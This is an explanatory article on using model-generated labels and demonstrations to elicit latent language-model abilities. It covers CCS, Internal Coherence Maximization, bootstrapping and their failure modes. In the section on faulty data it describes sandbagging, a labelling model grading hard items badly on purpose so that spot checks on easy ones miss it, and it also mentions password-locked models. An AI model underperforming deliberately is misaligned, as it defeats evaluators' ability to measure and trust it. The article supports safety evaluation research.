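# Using AI-generated training data to elicit AI capabilities, and when that data can be trusted

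## What capability elicitation is, and why AI outputs might replace human examples

Capability elicitation means getting an AI model to show an ability it already has. The models are mostly large language models, and developers elicit their abilities with carefully written prompts or further training on examples of a task. People used to write those examples, but developers now get many of them from AI systems, sometimes from the same model they are about to train. Whether this data can be trusted depends on what the training is for and what kinds of mistakes the data contains.

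A pretrained model is a language model that has only been trained to predict text. That text includes textbooks with correct solutions, forum threads with wrong ones and lists of exercises with no solutions, and the model learns to continue all of them. After an arithmetic word problem, it may produce a correct solution, a typical pupil's mistake or another exercise. The model may therefore score low on a maths test even if it can do the maths.

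Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measured how wide this gap can be. Their pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. They then searched for the shortest programs that would adapt each model to the task. A program's length is the compressed size of its script and everything it adds to the model (a prompt, training examples or new weights). A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes), which is too short to contain a course in arithmetic, raised the score of Olmo3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, to 72.2%.

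### How prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning work

Prompting changes only the model's input. A few-shot prompt puts several solved problems before the new one, which makes another correct solution the most likely continuation.

Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect complete worked answers, called demonstrations. An optimiser then adjusts the parameters to reduce the average of −log p(y|x) over the demonstrations, where p(y|x) is the probability the model assigns to the demonstrated answer y given the problem x. This makes everything in the demonstrations more probable, including any mistakes.

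Reinforcement learning does without demonstrations. The model generates several answers to each problem, a grader gives each answer a score called a reward, and the optimiser makes high-scoring answers more probable. Developers usually add a penalty, with weight β, for moving far from the pretrained model. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, write out the distribution q that best trades reward against this penalty:

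q(y|x) ∝ p₀(y|x) · exp(R(x,y)/β)

where p₀ is the pretrained model's distribution and R the reward. Suppose a pretrained model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. With β = 1 the formula raises the success rate only to about 5%. With β = 0.2 it raises it to about 75%. A jump of that size looks like a new skill, though the training has only multiplied a probability that was already there. If the pretrained probability were zero, no reward could raise it.

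Fine-tuning tends to elicit more of a model's capabilities than prompting does. In *The Elicitation Game*, researchers trained models to show certain abilities only when given a password, then tried to recover those abilities without it. Fine-tuning worked best, and few-shot prompting worked acceptably.

### Eliciting and teaching

Elicitation has to convey which task is meant. For example, a model might be asked to grade solutions to this problem: pencils come in boxes of 12, Maya buys 3 boxes and gives away 7 pencils, how many are left? One solution reads "3 × 12 = 36, 36 − 7 = 29". Another reads "3 × 12 = 38, 38 − 7 = 29", where two errors cancel out. The model may be able to spot both errors but still have no indication whether "correct" refers to the final number or to every step. One labelled example of the second kind shows which meaning is intended.

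*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) describes this in terms of information. If a learner is choosing among m possible rules and an example is compatible with only one of them, that example removes log₂ m bits of uncertainty, however short its label is. In the paper's illustration, "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all fitting replies to "What is 2 + 2?" until an example shows which kind is wanted.

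Teaching a model what it lacks takes more examples as the subject grows. In another of Donoway and colleagues' deliberately simplified models, a task consists of n separate concepts, and the learner must see each at least once. With random examples, this takes roughly n log n examples on average. For 100 concepts, the exact formula gives an average of about 519.

To distinguish elicitation from teaching in real training runs, Donoway and colleagues define the excess description length. It is the sum of a model's losses, −log p(label), over all n training examples, each measured before the model learns from that example, minus n times the finished model's average loss on new examples. This estimates how much the model has learned that generalizes beyond the training set. *Bits That Count* applies the measure to several model families and finds that elicitation needs orders of magnitude less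 information than teaching to reach comparable performance, in many cases a few bits from a single example. Elicitation can also require training very few parameters. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it.

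These results make self-generated data a plausible tool for elicitation. If the model only needs to learn that it should grade every step, labels that mostly follow that rule can be enough, and the model may be able to produce them itself. Self-generated data is a doubtful tool for teaching, because a model that lacks a fact cannot put it in its own training data. The fact has to come from something else, such as a calculator, a program that runs the code, a search over many attempts, or another model.

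However, even the choice of task is information that a model cannot always supply. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, built a set of poem pairs in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. Their method, which searches for labels that a pretrained model can predict from one another, did no better than chance. The model could read the poems well enough, but it had no way to infer the researchers' arbitrary preference. Self-generated labels can pick out a task only if it matches a concept that already stands out in the model, as mathematical correctness seems to.

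The line between eliciting an ability and teaching it is hard to draw. Donoway and colleagues point out that a latent ability and an absent one can produce the same score before training. Some of the early gain in training also comes from learning the answer format, which is neither eliciting nor teaching the ability itself. The training method doesn't settle the question either. Li and Liu object to treating supervised fine-tuning as imitation and reinforcement learning as discovery, because demonstrations from a stronger source can extend what a model can do, while rewards may only amplify what it already does. Their criterion is whether the pretrained model could produce the behaviour within a limited budget of sampling and search, and they accept that the answer varies with the budget. For example, a solution that turns up once in a thousand attempts is within reach for a laboratory that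 can run a thousand, but not for a user who makes ten.

It also varies with the score one aims for. The 545-byte program got Olmo3-32B to 72.2%, but Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that a smaller pretrained model, SmolLM3, kept improving on the same benchmark until programs reached about 6.2 gigabytes. These lengths are upper bounds, because nobody can compute the shortest possible program, and a better search might find shorter ones. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) leans more towards the view that post-training teaches. When the researchers transferred only the part of post-training they class as superficial to a base model, it still fell short of the fully trained model on maths and truthfulness. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that this method changes only the model's last layer, which yields neither short programs nor high scores, and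 that there is no reason to expect existing knowledge to be readable from that layer. Their reply seems right, but it doesn't show that the remaining gap is all elicitation.

A small number of bits is weaker evidence than it looks. First, Vergara-Browne and colleagues count the length of the finished program but not the labelled data and many trial runs used to find it, so a short program may still be one that only someone with correct answers could have written. Second, a few bits can carry new information. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a small model improves each answer using at most ten yes-or-no replies from a stronger one, which closes 23–72% of the performance gap on easier benchmarks and 7–38% on harder ones. These replies are hints about the answer to each problem, and the stronger model had to provide them.

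### What elicitation is for

One reason to elicit an ability is to measure it. Before a company releases a model, its evaluators want to know the most that the model could do, including in areas such as hacking, where they would prefer it to be weak. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines elicitation as a procedure that puts an upper bound on a model's performance in use. Strictly, though, a test gives only a lower bound. A model that scores 60% after fine-tuning can do at least that well, and the evaluators must argue separately that no better method would have produced a higher score. The more serious error here is to miss an ability, and evaluators have made it before. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) refers to numerous cases in which people brought out a model's latent abilities, sometimes long after its release.

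The other reason is to obtain useful work, such as a proof, a program or a piece of safety research. Here the danger is that someone relies on wrong output.

The two purposes put different demands on generated data. An evaluator who has a small, trusted test set can train on very doubtful examples, because a high test score demonstrates the ability however bad the training data was. A low score demonstrates little, since the ability may be missing or the data may be bad. Someone who wants a model's help with problems that nobody can check has no such test, so faults in the training data pass unchecked into the model's work.

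### Where human examples fall short

The most obvious difficulty with human examples is their cost. Recruiters advertise $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). At Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI laboratories, the average is $111 an hour according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, and the company's chief executive says demand is three to four times what he can supply. A task that needs tens of thousands of examples is therefore expensive even when experts can be found.

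Paying annotators more does not help once the model is better at the task than they are. Wen and colleagues tested this with pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, where the task was to identify the man's. Five human annotators were right 60% of the time. A pretrained model reached 80%, whether its examples used gold labels, based on what the bloggers said about themselves, or labels it generated itself. It did worse when its examples used the annotators' labels. The task is unusual and the human score is based on 100 test pairs, but this is a clear test because the right answers do not depend on anyone's judgement.

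Redwood Research adds that a good human demonstration can be the wrong thing to imitate. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, AI agents called the scoring function about eight times as often as the human experts did. An agent that copied the humans and called it less often might do worse. Similarly, if human graders cannot tell excellent work from work that merely looks excellent, reinforcement learning will reward work for looking excellent. Redwood Research thinks this may become serious only when models are far more capable than people, since a grader can spend a week on something that an agent produced in five minutes. But paying an expert for a week per example brings back the problem of cost.

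Model-written answers have largely replaced human ones for training models to follow instructions. Lambert's textbook on post-training (the stage that turns a pretrained model into a finished assistant), *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, says that humans were once the only source of sufficiently good answers and reliable feedback. His lecture slides, *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-Training Methods*, date the change to the arrival of models of GPT-4's class. According to the publisher's summary of his chapter on the subject, Manning's *Synthetic Data*, language models are used at every stage of post-training. They write prompts and answers, judge which of two answers is better, and filter the results.

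According to Manning's summary, people are still responsible for the hardest problems, the reference answers and the design of tests. Dagens PS reports that Mercor's revenue reached a rate of $2 billion a year in June, and that its experts now mostly write problems difficult enough to make a model fail and then correct the model's answer. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that would automate much of this remaining work by having the model generate data, select it and learn from it in a loop without human correction.

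### Who generates the data, and in what form

Generated data comes as labels, demonstrations or rewards. For the pencil problem, a label is the word "correct" or "incorrect" beside someone's solution. A demonstration is a full worked solution for the model to imitate. A reward is the score a grading model gives to each solution from the model in training. Developers often convert one form into another. For example, they commonly train a reward model on labels that compare two answers, then use its scores for reinforcement learning.

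The source of the training data matters more than its form, because it limits what a gain in performance can mean. When a model trains on its own outputs and no tool or checker has sorted them, the data adds no outside information, so an improvement is good evidence of elicitation. When a weaker model supplies the labels, as in weak-to-strong training, the student sees mistakes it might not have made itself, and researchers hope it will follow the intended task rather than copy the mistakes. Training on a stronger model's outputs, which practitioners call distillation, is the most common use of generated data, and it can teach new capabilities as well as elicit existing ones. If a model's score rises after an evaluator fine-tunes it on a stronger model's solutions, the higher score doesn't show what the model could do beforehand.

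### Three ways in which generated data can be bad

Generated data is trustworthy for a purpose if a model trained on it does the task about as well as it would if trained on correct data, and learns nothing else from it. Three kinds of fault can make data untrustworthy, and the grading task shows how their effects differ.

Scattered mistakes have no pattern for a model to learn. Suppose a labelling model grades 1,000 solutions and gets 100 of them wrong at random. No general rule reproduces those 100 labels, so the rule that fits the other 900 remains the best predictor of the next label. Donoway and colleagues consider the extreme case where every label is random among k options. The total loss from predicting n labels during training is about n log k, and the finished model would have the same loss on n new examples, so the excess description length is zero. A model can memorise such labels,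 but it learns nothing general from them. Scattered mistakes therefore mostly waste examples, and averaging several labels for each solution removes many of them.

Systematic mistakes have a pattern that the trained model can learn. Suppose the labelling model accepts any solution that ends in the right number, including the one with "38 − 7 = 29". If the model in training has the same tendency, taking the most frequent of twenty verdicts from it returns the same wrong label with greater confidence, and nothing in the data will look surprising. Manning's summary gives a rule of thumb for preference data: AI labels have less noise but more bias than human labels. A developer who switches from human to AI labels therefore tends to replace errors that averaging removes with errors that it doesn't.

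The remaining problem is how the model that produces the data behaves. A labelling model might grade easy problems correctly and hard ones badly even though it could do better, which researchers call sandbagging. An inspector who rechecks only the easy problems, because the hard ones take too much work, will find nothing wrong. The data might also pass on traits that inspecting its content can't reveal. A model trained on worked solutions that are correct in every line could still pick up an unrelated trait from the model that wrote them.

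## Labels that a model assigns to its own training examples

A developer can have a model label its own training examples and then fine-tune it on those labels. Asking a pretrained model about one example at a time gives poor labels. When Wen and colleagues asked a pretrained Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters whether solutions to GSM8K problems were correct, it was right 48% of the time, no better than guessing. More successful methods label many examples together, so that each label is evidence about the others. On standard benchmarks, the resulting labels can be almost as useful as gold labels. The model's labels are far less reliable when the data contains a pattern that the model picks up more readily than the truth.

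### Consistency in place of correct answers

The approach began with Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). CCS uses a model's activations, the numbers the network computes internally while processing a text, rather than its written answers.

The researchers turned each yes-no question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The most obvious difference between the two sets of activations is that one comes from texts ending in "Yes" and the other from texts ending in "No". To remove it, the researchers subtracted the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" statement and the average "No" activation from every "No" statement. They then trained a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as its input, to give each statement a probability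 of being true. If p⁺ is the probability for the "Yes" statement and p⁻ the probability for the "No" statement, training minimises the average of:

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second penalises the uninformative solution of giving every statement a probability of 0.5. The calculation doesn't use correct answers, though the researchers used them afterwards to decide which of the probe's two groups meant "yes".

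Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for direct prompting and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct answers. It also remained accurate with misleading prompts. When wrongly answered questions came before the real one, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9% under direct prompting, while CCS stayed above 82% on the same model.

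Burns and colleagues argued that few features other than truth would satisfy both conditions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that every yes-or-no property of the questions satisfies them. For example, a probe makes both terms zero if it gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 to questions containing the letter z, and the reverse to all other questions. The formula does not favour truth over such properties, so which one the probe learns depends on what is most prominent in the activations.

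Farquhar and colleagues then showed that this happens in practice. They took film reviews that CCS could sort into positive and negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy fell to chance, 50%, and many probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt mentioned what a character called Alice thought of the film, and the probes learned Alice's opinion instead of the reviewer's. A property that stands out to a model in this way is called salient, and every unsupervised method depends on the intended property being salient enough.

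### How Internal Coherence Maximization chooses labels

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which Wen and colleagues published in June 2025, keeps a consistency requirement and adds a stronger one: a pretrained model should be able to predict each label from all the others. To measure this, the researchers put the other labelled examples into the prompt and read off the probability that the model gives to the remaining label. The score of a labelled dataset D is:

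U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

P(D) is the mutual predictability, the sum over all examples of log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples), where xᵢ is an example and yᵢ its label. I(D) is the penalty for contradictions. Each pair of examples with conflicting labels adds 2 to it, because the sum counts the pair in both orders. The weight α sets how much predictability matters relative to consistency.

Suppose a model labels two contradictory claims for each of two questions: 3 × 12 is 36 or 38, and 36 − 7 is 29 or 31. One labelling marks 36 and 29 as true and the other claims as false, and the model predicts each label with probability 0.9 given the other three labelled claims. Another labelling marks all four claims as true. The model predicts these labels more easily, say with probability 0.95 each, because every label in the prompt is "true", but this labelling accepts contradictory claims on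 both questions.

| Labelling | Mutual predictability | Conflicts | Score with α = 1 | Score with α = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One true claim per question | 4 · log 0.9 ≈ −0.42 | 0 | −0.42 | −21.07 |
| All claims true | 4 · log 0.95 ≈ −0.21 | 4 | −4.21 | −14.26 |

With α = 1, the sensible labelling scores highest by a wide margin, but "all true" scores highest once α is above about 18.5. Wen and colleagues start with α = 50 and sometimes lower it to 30 or 20, so the penalty alone is too weak to prevent contradictions in this example. They also found that searching for a high score on real data still left many inconsistent labels, so ICM repairs contradictions in a separate step.

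Trying every possible labelling of 2,000 examples is out of the question, so ICM searches step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, usually 8, and repairs any contradictions among them.
2. It draws another example, which may already have a label, and assigns whichever label the model finds most probable given the rest. Unlabelled examples that share a question with labelled ones come up more often.
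3. It repairs any contradiction the new label has caused. For two contradictory claims, the consistent options are true and false, false and true, or both false, and ICM keeps the one with the highest score.
4. It compares the new score with the old one. If the score has risen, the change stays. If it has fallen by d, the change stays with probability exp(−d/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls as the search goes on.

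ICM repairs inconsistent labels before it decides whether to keep a new one, so that it can keep a correct label that conflicts with older wrong ones. If the model had already marked 38 as true, marking 36 as true would create a contradiction, which the repair step could resolve by changing the label of 38.

As the temperature falls, the search becomes less likely to keep labels that lower the score. With α = 50, a new label that the model predicts with probability 0.9 lowers the score by about 5.3, unless it makes other labels easier to predict. ICM would keep that label 59% of the time at the starting temperature of 10, but less than 2% of the time after 1,000 steps, when the temperature is about 1.3. Wen and colleagues therefore reduce α when the search rejects too many labels. They choose the new value based on the speed of the search, without using gold labels.

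The search starts with eight randomly labelled examples, which show the model what the task looks like while leaving few mistakes to undo. Without any examples, the model performs near chance because it has too little context to recognise the task. If all the examples start with random labels, or with the model's own first guesses, the search often gets stuck. When Wen and colleagues started with entirely wrong labels on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, accuracy dropped only moderately.

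### Comparisons with gold and human labels

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on about 2,000 to 2,500 training examples per task. On GSM8K, the model reached 77.0% with ICM's labels and 78.1% with gold labels. On TruthfulQA, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached 90.9% with ICM's labels and 92.0% with gold labels. The 8-billion-parameter model did moderately worse on TruthfulQA with ICM's labels than with gold labels, as one would expect if the method relies on knowledge the model already has.

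In the third benchmark, Alpaca, the task is to choose the more helpful and harmless of two replies to a user. ICM's labels gave much better results than the human labels that came with the dataset. However, each human training label came from one annotator, while the gold labels in the test were majority votes among four people, so the result shows only that ICM came closer to a human consensus than single annotators did.

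ICM also produced the labels that matched gold labels on the pairs of blog posts, where human annotators did much worse. This is the best evidence in this work that a model's own labels can elicit an ability beyond that of its human supervisors.

To test whether the models were simply insensitive to wrong labels, Wen and colleagues randomly flipped some gold labels until the set was exactly as accurate as ICM's. With many labelled examples in the prompt, ICM's labels gave substantially better results than the flipped set. The researchers suspect that ICM's mistakes interfere less than random ones because they fit the model's understanding of the task. If so, the accuracy of a set of labels is a poor guide to how well it elicits an ability.

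The most ambitious experiment used ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The training examples were too long to fit together in one prompt, so the researchers used a variant that splits the data into parts, fine-tunes the model on all but one and relabels the part left out. Where labels conflict, the variant keeps the one with the highest confidence. The researchers labeled 5,000 pairs of replies this way, according to which reply was more helpful, harmless and honest. They then trained a reward model on the labels and used that model in reinforcement learning.

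On RewardBench, a test for reward models, a Claude 4 Sonnet reward model trained on the 5,000 self-labelled pairs did 6% better than one trained on 512 human-labelled pairs. A reward model trained on 5,000 human labels did better still on average. Much of its advantage came from two difficult sections, hard conversations and mathematics, where it scored 66% and most of the other reward models scored close to chance.

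The finished assistants showed a similar pattern. On the reward model that Anthropic uses for Claude 4 Opus, the assistant trained without human labels scored about the same on average as the one trained with them. It scored higher on chat and safety, and lower on maths and code. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the limits of what the model already knows.

Even without human labels, the method relied on people to choose the 5,000 pairs and write the sentence about being helpful, harmless and honest. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary on Anthropic's blog, says that ICM still needs a task description or a written set of principles from people, because it gives limited control over the resulting model's behaviour. The summary covers an earlier experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which the assistant trained without human labels won 60% of comparisons against a human-supervised counterpart.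 Both did much worse than the released Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had much more training and won 92% of comparisons against the human-supervised one.

### Why coherent labels are often correct

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* that when a model improves without anyone supplying correct answers, the improvement comes from pretraining. A pretrained model has already learned which answers tend to occur together in text, and searching for labels that fit together recovers some of that information.

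They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of their joint probability, which they calculate one answer at a time:

log P(y₁) + log P(y₂ | y₁) + log P(y₃ | y₁, y₂) + …

With base-2 logarithms, the negative of this sum is the number of bits that an ideal compression scheme based on the model would need to encode the answers. A highly coherent set of answers therefore has a short description, and looking for such a set is a form of Occam's razor. Qiu and colleagues prove that when some gold labels are available, accuracy on new examples is roughly at least the accuracy on the gold-labelled ones, minus a penalty that grows with the length of the description and shrinks with the number of gold labels. The best guarantee comes from the distribution closest to the one that generated the true answers. Qiu and colleagues argue that in practice this means a pretrained model, since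 it was trained on the largest sample of data.

This account helps explain when the method should fail, since a popular misconception that the model has learned will also score as coherent. It's a weaker reason for trusting ICM, because the penalty has the number of gold labels in its denominator, so the guarantee disappears when there are none. Qiu and colleagues offer only a conjecture for the fully unsupervised case.

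ICM also maximises a slightly different quantity from the joint probability, since it predicts each label from all the others instead of building them up in order. Suppose a model gives two claims a 0.9 probability of being labelled "true, false" and a 0.1 probability of "false, true". Given either label, the model is certain of the other, so ICM's mutual predictability is log 1 + log 1 = 0 for both labellings, even though one is much more likely. The joint probability does distinguish them, because it includes the probability of the first label on its own. Its logarithm is log 0.9 ≈ −0.11 for the likely labelling and log 0.1 ≈ −2.30 for the unlikely one. Real datasets are rarely so extreme, but the example shows how labels can support one another without being right. Qiu and colleagues note that philosophers have raised the same worry about circularity in theories where beliefs justify each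 other.

### Simpler methods that work almost as well

ICM has several parts, and its results don't show which of them matter. *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tests some of the parts separately on the same datasets. The two projects share an author, Fabien Roger, so they are not wholly independent.

The simplest method puts a few examples into the prompt with random labels, half true and half false. The labels contain no information about which answers are right, but the examples show the model what kind of question to expect and which words to answer with. This method recovered between 53% and 93% of the gap between a prompt with no examples and one with many gold-labelled examples. On Alpaca, a single randomly labelled example came within a percentage point of gold labels. The difference was larger on GSM8K, where the model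 reached about 61% with random labels, compared with about 68% with gold labels.

The next method, bootstrapping, feeds the model's own answers back to it. The researchers first had the model label some data without any examples in the prompt. They then put eight of those answers in the prompt to label a new batch, and finally put 128 answers from that batch in the prompt. They combined this with a consistency rule. When solutions to a GSM8K problem give different numbers, the rule takes the solution the model is most confident is correct, then marks all solutions with that number as true and the rest as false.

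With prompts, consistent bootstrapping recovered 83–100% of the gap. Fine-tuning on the labels it produced recovered 91–99% of the gap between the untrained model and one fine-tuned on gold labels. The method doesn't explicitly search for mutually predictable labels, although each round probably makes the labels more predictable from one another.

Shrivastava and colleagues conclude that matching gold labels on these benchmarks is not very difficult. That seems right, so ICM's results are only weak evidence that its search is the best way to elicit the models' abilities, though they are still good evidence that the models already had them. The two groups disagree about the importance of consistency. Wen and colleagues call it the less important part of ICM because removing it often left the best runs as good as before. On Alpaca, however, the search without it almost always gave every example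 the same label. Shrivastava and colleagues consider consistency one of the two most useful parts. The difference is probably because mutual predictability already forces many labels to agree with each other in ICM, whereas simple bootstrapping has no other way to catch contradictions.

Their attempt to run ICM itself went badly. They used the published code and settings that Wen and colleagues confirmed, but the accuracy of ICM's labels on Alpaca rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the program had labelled all 256 examples. On the blog posts, accuracy peaked at about 65% and declined to about 60%. Stopping at the peak would have given a better result, but finding the peak requires gold labels. Other researchers told them of similar problems. However, one of ICM's authors had replicated the original findings on a pretrained Claude 3.5 Haiku with separately written code. The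 method can evidently work, but it isn't safe to assume that any given run has worked.

ICM is also slow. At each step the model predicts every label collected so far, so the total computation grows with the square of the number of examples. Labelling 256 examples with a 70-billion-parameter model took hours on four high-end graphics processors. Bootstrapping labelled 1,000 examples in about 40 minutes.

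The prompts that Wen and colleagues used ended in a space, which tends to make Llama models produce a number instead of a word. Removing the space improved the results a little for prompts without examples and more for prompts with randomly labelled ones, so the original experiments somewhat overstated how badly the simplest methods do. On the blog posts, Shrivastava and colleagues measured about 75% for a prompt with no examples, compared with about 65% for Wen and colleagues. They aren't sure why their figure was higher, but gold labels gave only about 78%, which left little room for improvement.

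The other problem is that correct answers leaked into the supposedly unsupervised method on TruthfulQA. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the consistency rule for this dataset came from the gold labels. Two answers to a question had to share a label if their gold labels matched, and have different labels if they didn't. One question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its country's government, and four of the proposed answers are London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. All four have the same gold label, so the model has to label them all true or all false. Since they contradict each other, "all false" is the easy choice. A model that recognises one obviously wrong answer can therefore label the other three correctly without assessing them. The 90.9% on TruthfulQA therefore partly reflects the gold labels, and the GSM8K result is better evidence for the method.

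### What happens with more training examples

All these comparisons used around 2,000 training examples. Shrivastava and colleagues repeated some of them on GSM8K and Alpaca, which are large enough to provide about 30,000. Fine-tuning on gold labels improved by about 10 percentage points. The unsupervised methods improved less, and in most cases not at all. Some collapsed to between 50% and 55% within one or two passes through the data, because the model kept generating new labels while it trained. Generating all the labels in advance prevented the collapse, but consistent bootstrapping still gained nothing from the larger dataset.

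Shrivastava and colleagues explain the difference by suggesting that a few thousand examples mainly elicit an ability, which both kinds of label can do. Tens of thousands probably also teach the model something new, which only labels from outside can do. Another explanation fits the results equally well. The mistakes in self-generated labels are systematic, so 30,000 of them repeat the errors of the first 2,000, while more gold labels help the model correct errors it started with. Under either explanation, a developer who already has a few thousand self-labelled examples gains little from producing more. The researchers did not run ICM at this scale, so it might do better than the simpler methods.

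### Tests on less convenient data

The standard benchmarks have three convenient properties that real tasks may lack: they contain about as many true examples as false ones, every example has a right answer, and nothing in the data is more salient than the truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) tests prompting methods and probes on datasets built without these properties. The probes include CCS and a simpler one, PCA, which uses the direction along which the difference between "Yes" and "No" activations varies most across examples. The paper uses bootstrapped prompting in place of ICM because of the compute ICM requires, and it tests no method that fine-tunes the model. Its results are therefore a reason for caution about ICM, though they don't test it directly.

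**Salient features other than truth.** The researchers took GSM8K problems with one correct and one incorrect solution, and added a distraction unrelated to which was correct. In one version, the prompt said that a professor had given a certain answer, which matched one of the two solutions at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding exclamation and question marks to one solution changed most results by less than 5 points, and rewriting one solution in a different tense changed most by less than 2. The harm seems to depend on how salient the feature is to the model, with an authority's opinion being more salient than grammar.

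The researchers also used political statements from a fact-checking website, labelled for both accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched political leaning better than accuracy, as they should. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, almost every method still followed political leaning. Similarly, when the prompt asked whether online comments were sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapped prompting labelled them at least as much by toxicity as by sexual explicitness.

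These tests are more troubling than the experiment with poems about the sun, where nobody had told the model what "better" meant. In these tests, the prompt named the right concept in words the model could understand, but the methods found a different one. A clear task description is therefore not enough to make the intended concept the most salient.

**Unbalanced data.** Someone who wants a model to detect malicious code will probably have many harmless examples and few malicious ones, and may not know how many are malicious. To imitate this, Canavan and colleagues used sequences of ten computer commands. Some sequences downloaded and ran dummy malware. In the training sets, 50%, 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe. They measured AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random malicious sequence as more suspicious than a random safe one. Guessing gives 0.5.

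When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no method that learned from them scored above 0.75. Performance was already low with balanced data, which *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, the researchers' own summary, attributes to other salient features such as length. The dataset also has a flaw that makes the scores hard to interpret. A weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones, so a method could partly tell the two groups apart by whether the weaker model had written any of the commands.

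On GSM8K the effect of imbalance was less uniform. When every solution in the training set was correct, CCS and PCA did much worse than with balanced data, because every claim followed by "True" was then a true statement and every claim followed by "False" was a false one. Subtracting each group's average therefore removed the difference between truth and falsehood along with the difference between the two words. By the same reasoning, a training set of only incorrect solutions should be just as bad, but the probes trained on one did as well as with balanced data or better. Canavan and colleagues call this surprising and have no explanation for it.

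**Questions without an answer.** A good method should be confident about questions the model can answer and uncertain about the rest. Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions, such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. Correct solutions should score high, incorrect ones low, and opinions somewhere in between.

They measured this by the share of the variation in scores that came from the maths problems:

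relative confidence = ½ · Var(maths scores) / Var(all scores)

where the two kinds of question have equal weight in the denominator. If a method gives +1 to correct solutions, −1 to an equal number of incorrect ones and 0 to every opinion, the result is 1. If it also splits the opinions evenly into +1 and −1, the result is 0.5. All the methods stayed below 0.6, including some that were good at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. CCS learned to separate maths from politics. Bootstrapped prompting ended up marking every liberal answer as correct.

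The researchers acknowledge that their mixture of school maths and politics is artificial, but the problem may also occur in practice. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, by Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, applies ICM to three benchmarks of moral judgement, partly because correct labels for moral questions are so difficult to construct. The lack of agreed labels also makes it difficult to notice when a method has treated one side's opinion as fact.

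Canavan and colleagues could detect all these failures because they had gold labels for their test sets. Someone using the same methods on a task that people can't judge would see confident, mutually consistent labels whether the method had found the truth or the professor's opinion.

### Adding labels for easier tasks

A possible remedy is to give the model some correct labels for a task easy enough for people to check. Researchers call it easy-to-hard generalization when training on easy examples improves performance on hard ones. This approach avoids the problem with unsupervised methods because the easy labels give the model some information about which concept the developer wants.

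The evidence is mixed on how well models generalize from easy examples to hard problems. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024), a model that saw easy examples, such as third-grade problems, did almost as well on college problems as a model that saw college-level examples. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), models trained only on easy chess puzzles got better at easy ones but underperformed on hard ones, compared with the same models trained on all the puzzles. However, the difficulty ratings came from human players, and a puzzle that is easy for a person can be hard for a model.

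The difference between eliciting and teaching may account for part of this. A model that knows college-level material can learn from third-grade problems that it is supposed to answer correctly, but a model that can't yet solve hard chess puzzles needs to see how they work. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) proposes a method for the second case. Models trained to solve easy tasks often fail on hard ones, so the paper instead trains a model to judge solutions to easy tasks, then uses it to supervise another model on harder tasks. This assumes that the ability to judge solutions carries over to harder tasks better than the ability to produce them.

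Canavan and colleagues tried an extreme version of easy-to-hard generalization. They trained a probe on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to detect malicious commands. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, the best result on the unbalanced data. The imbalance didn't affect the probe because it wasn't trained on that data. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it reached 0.67, although CCS had reached 0.75 on balanced data.

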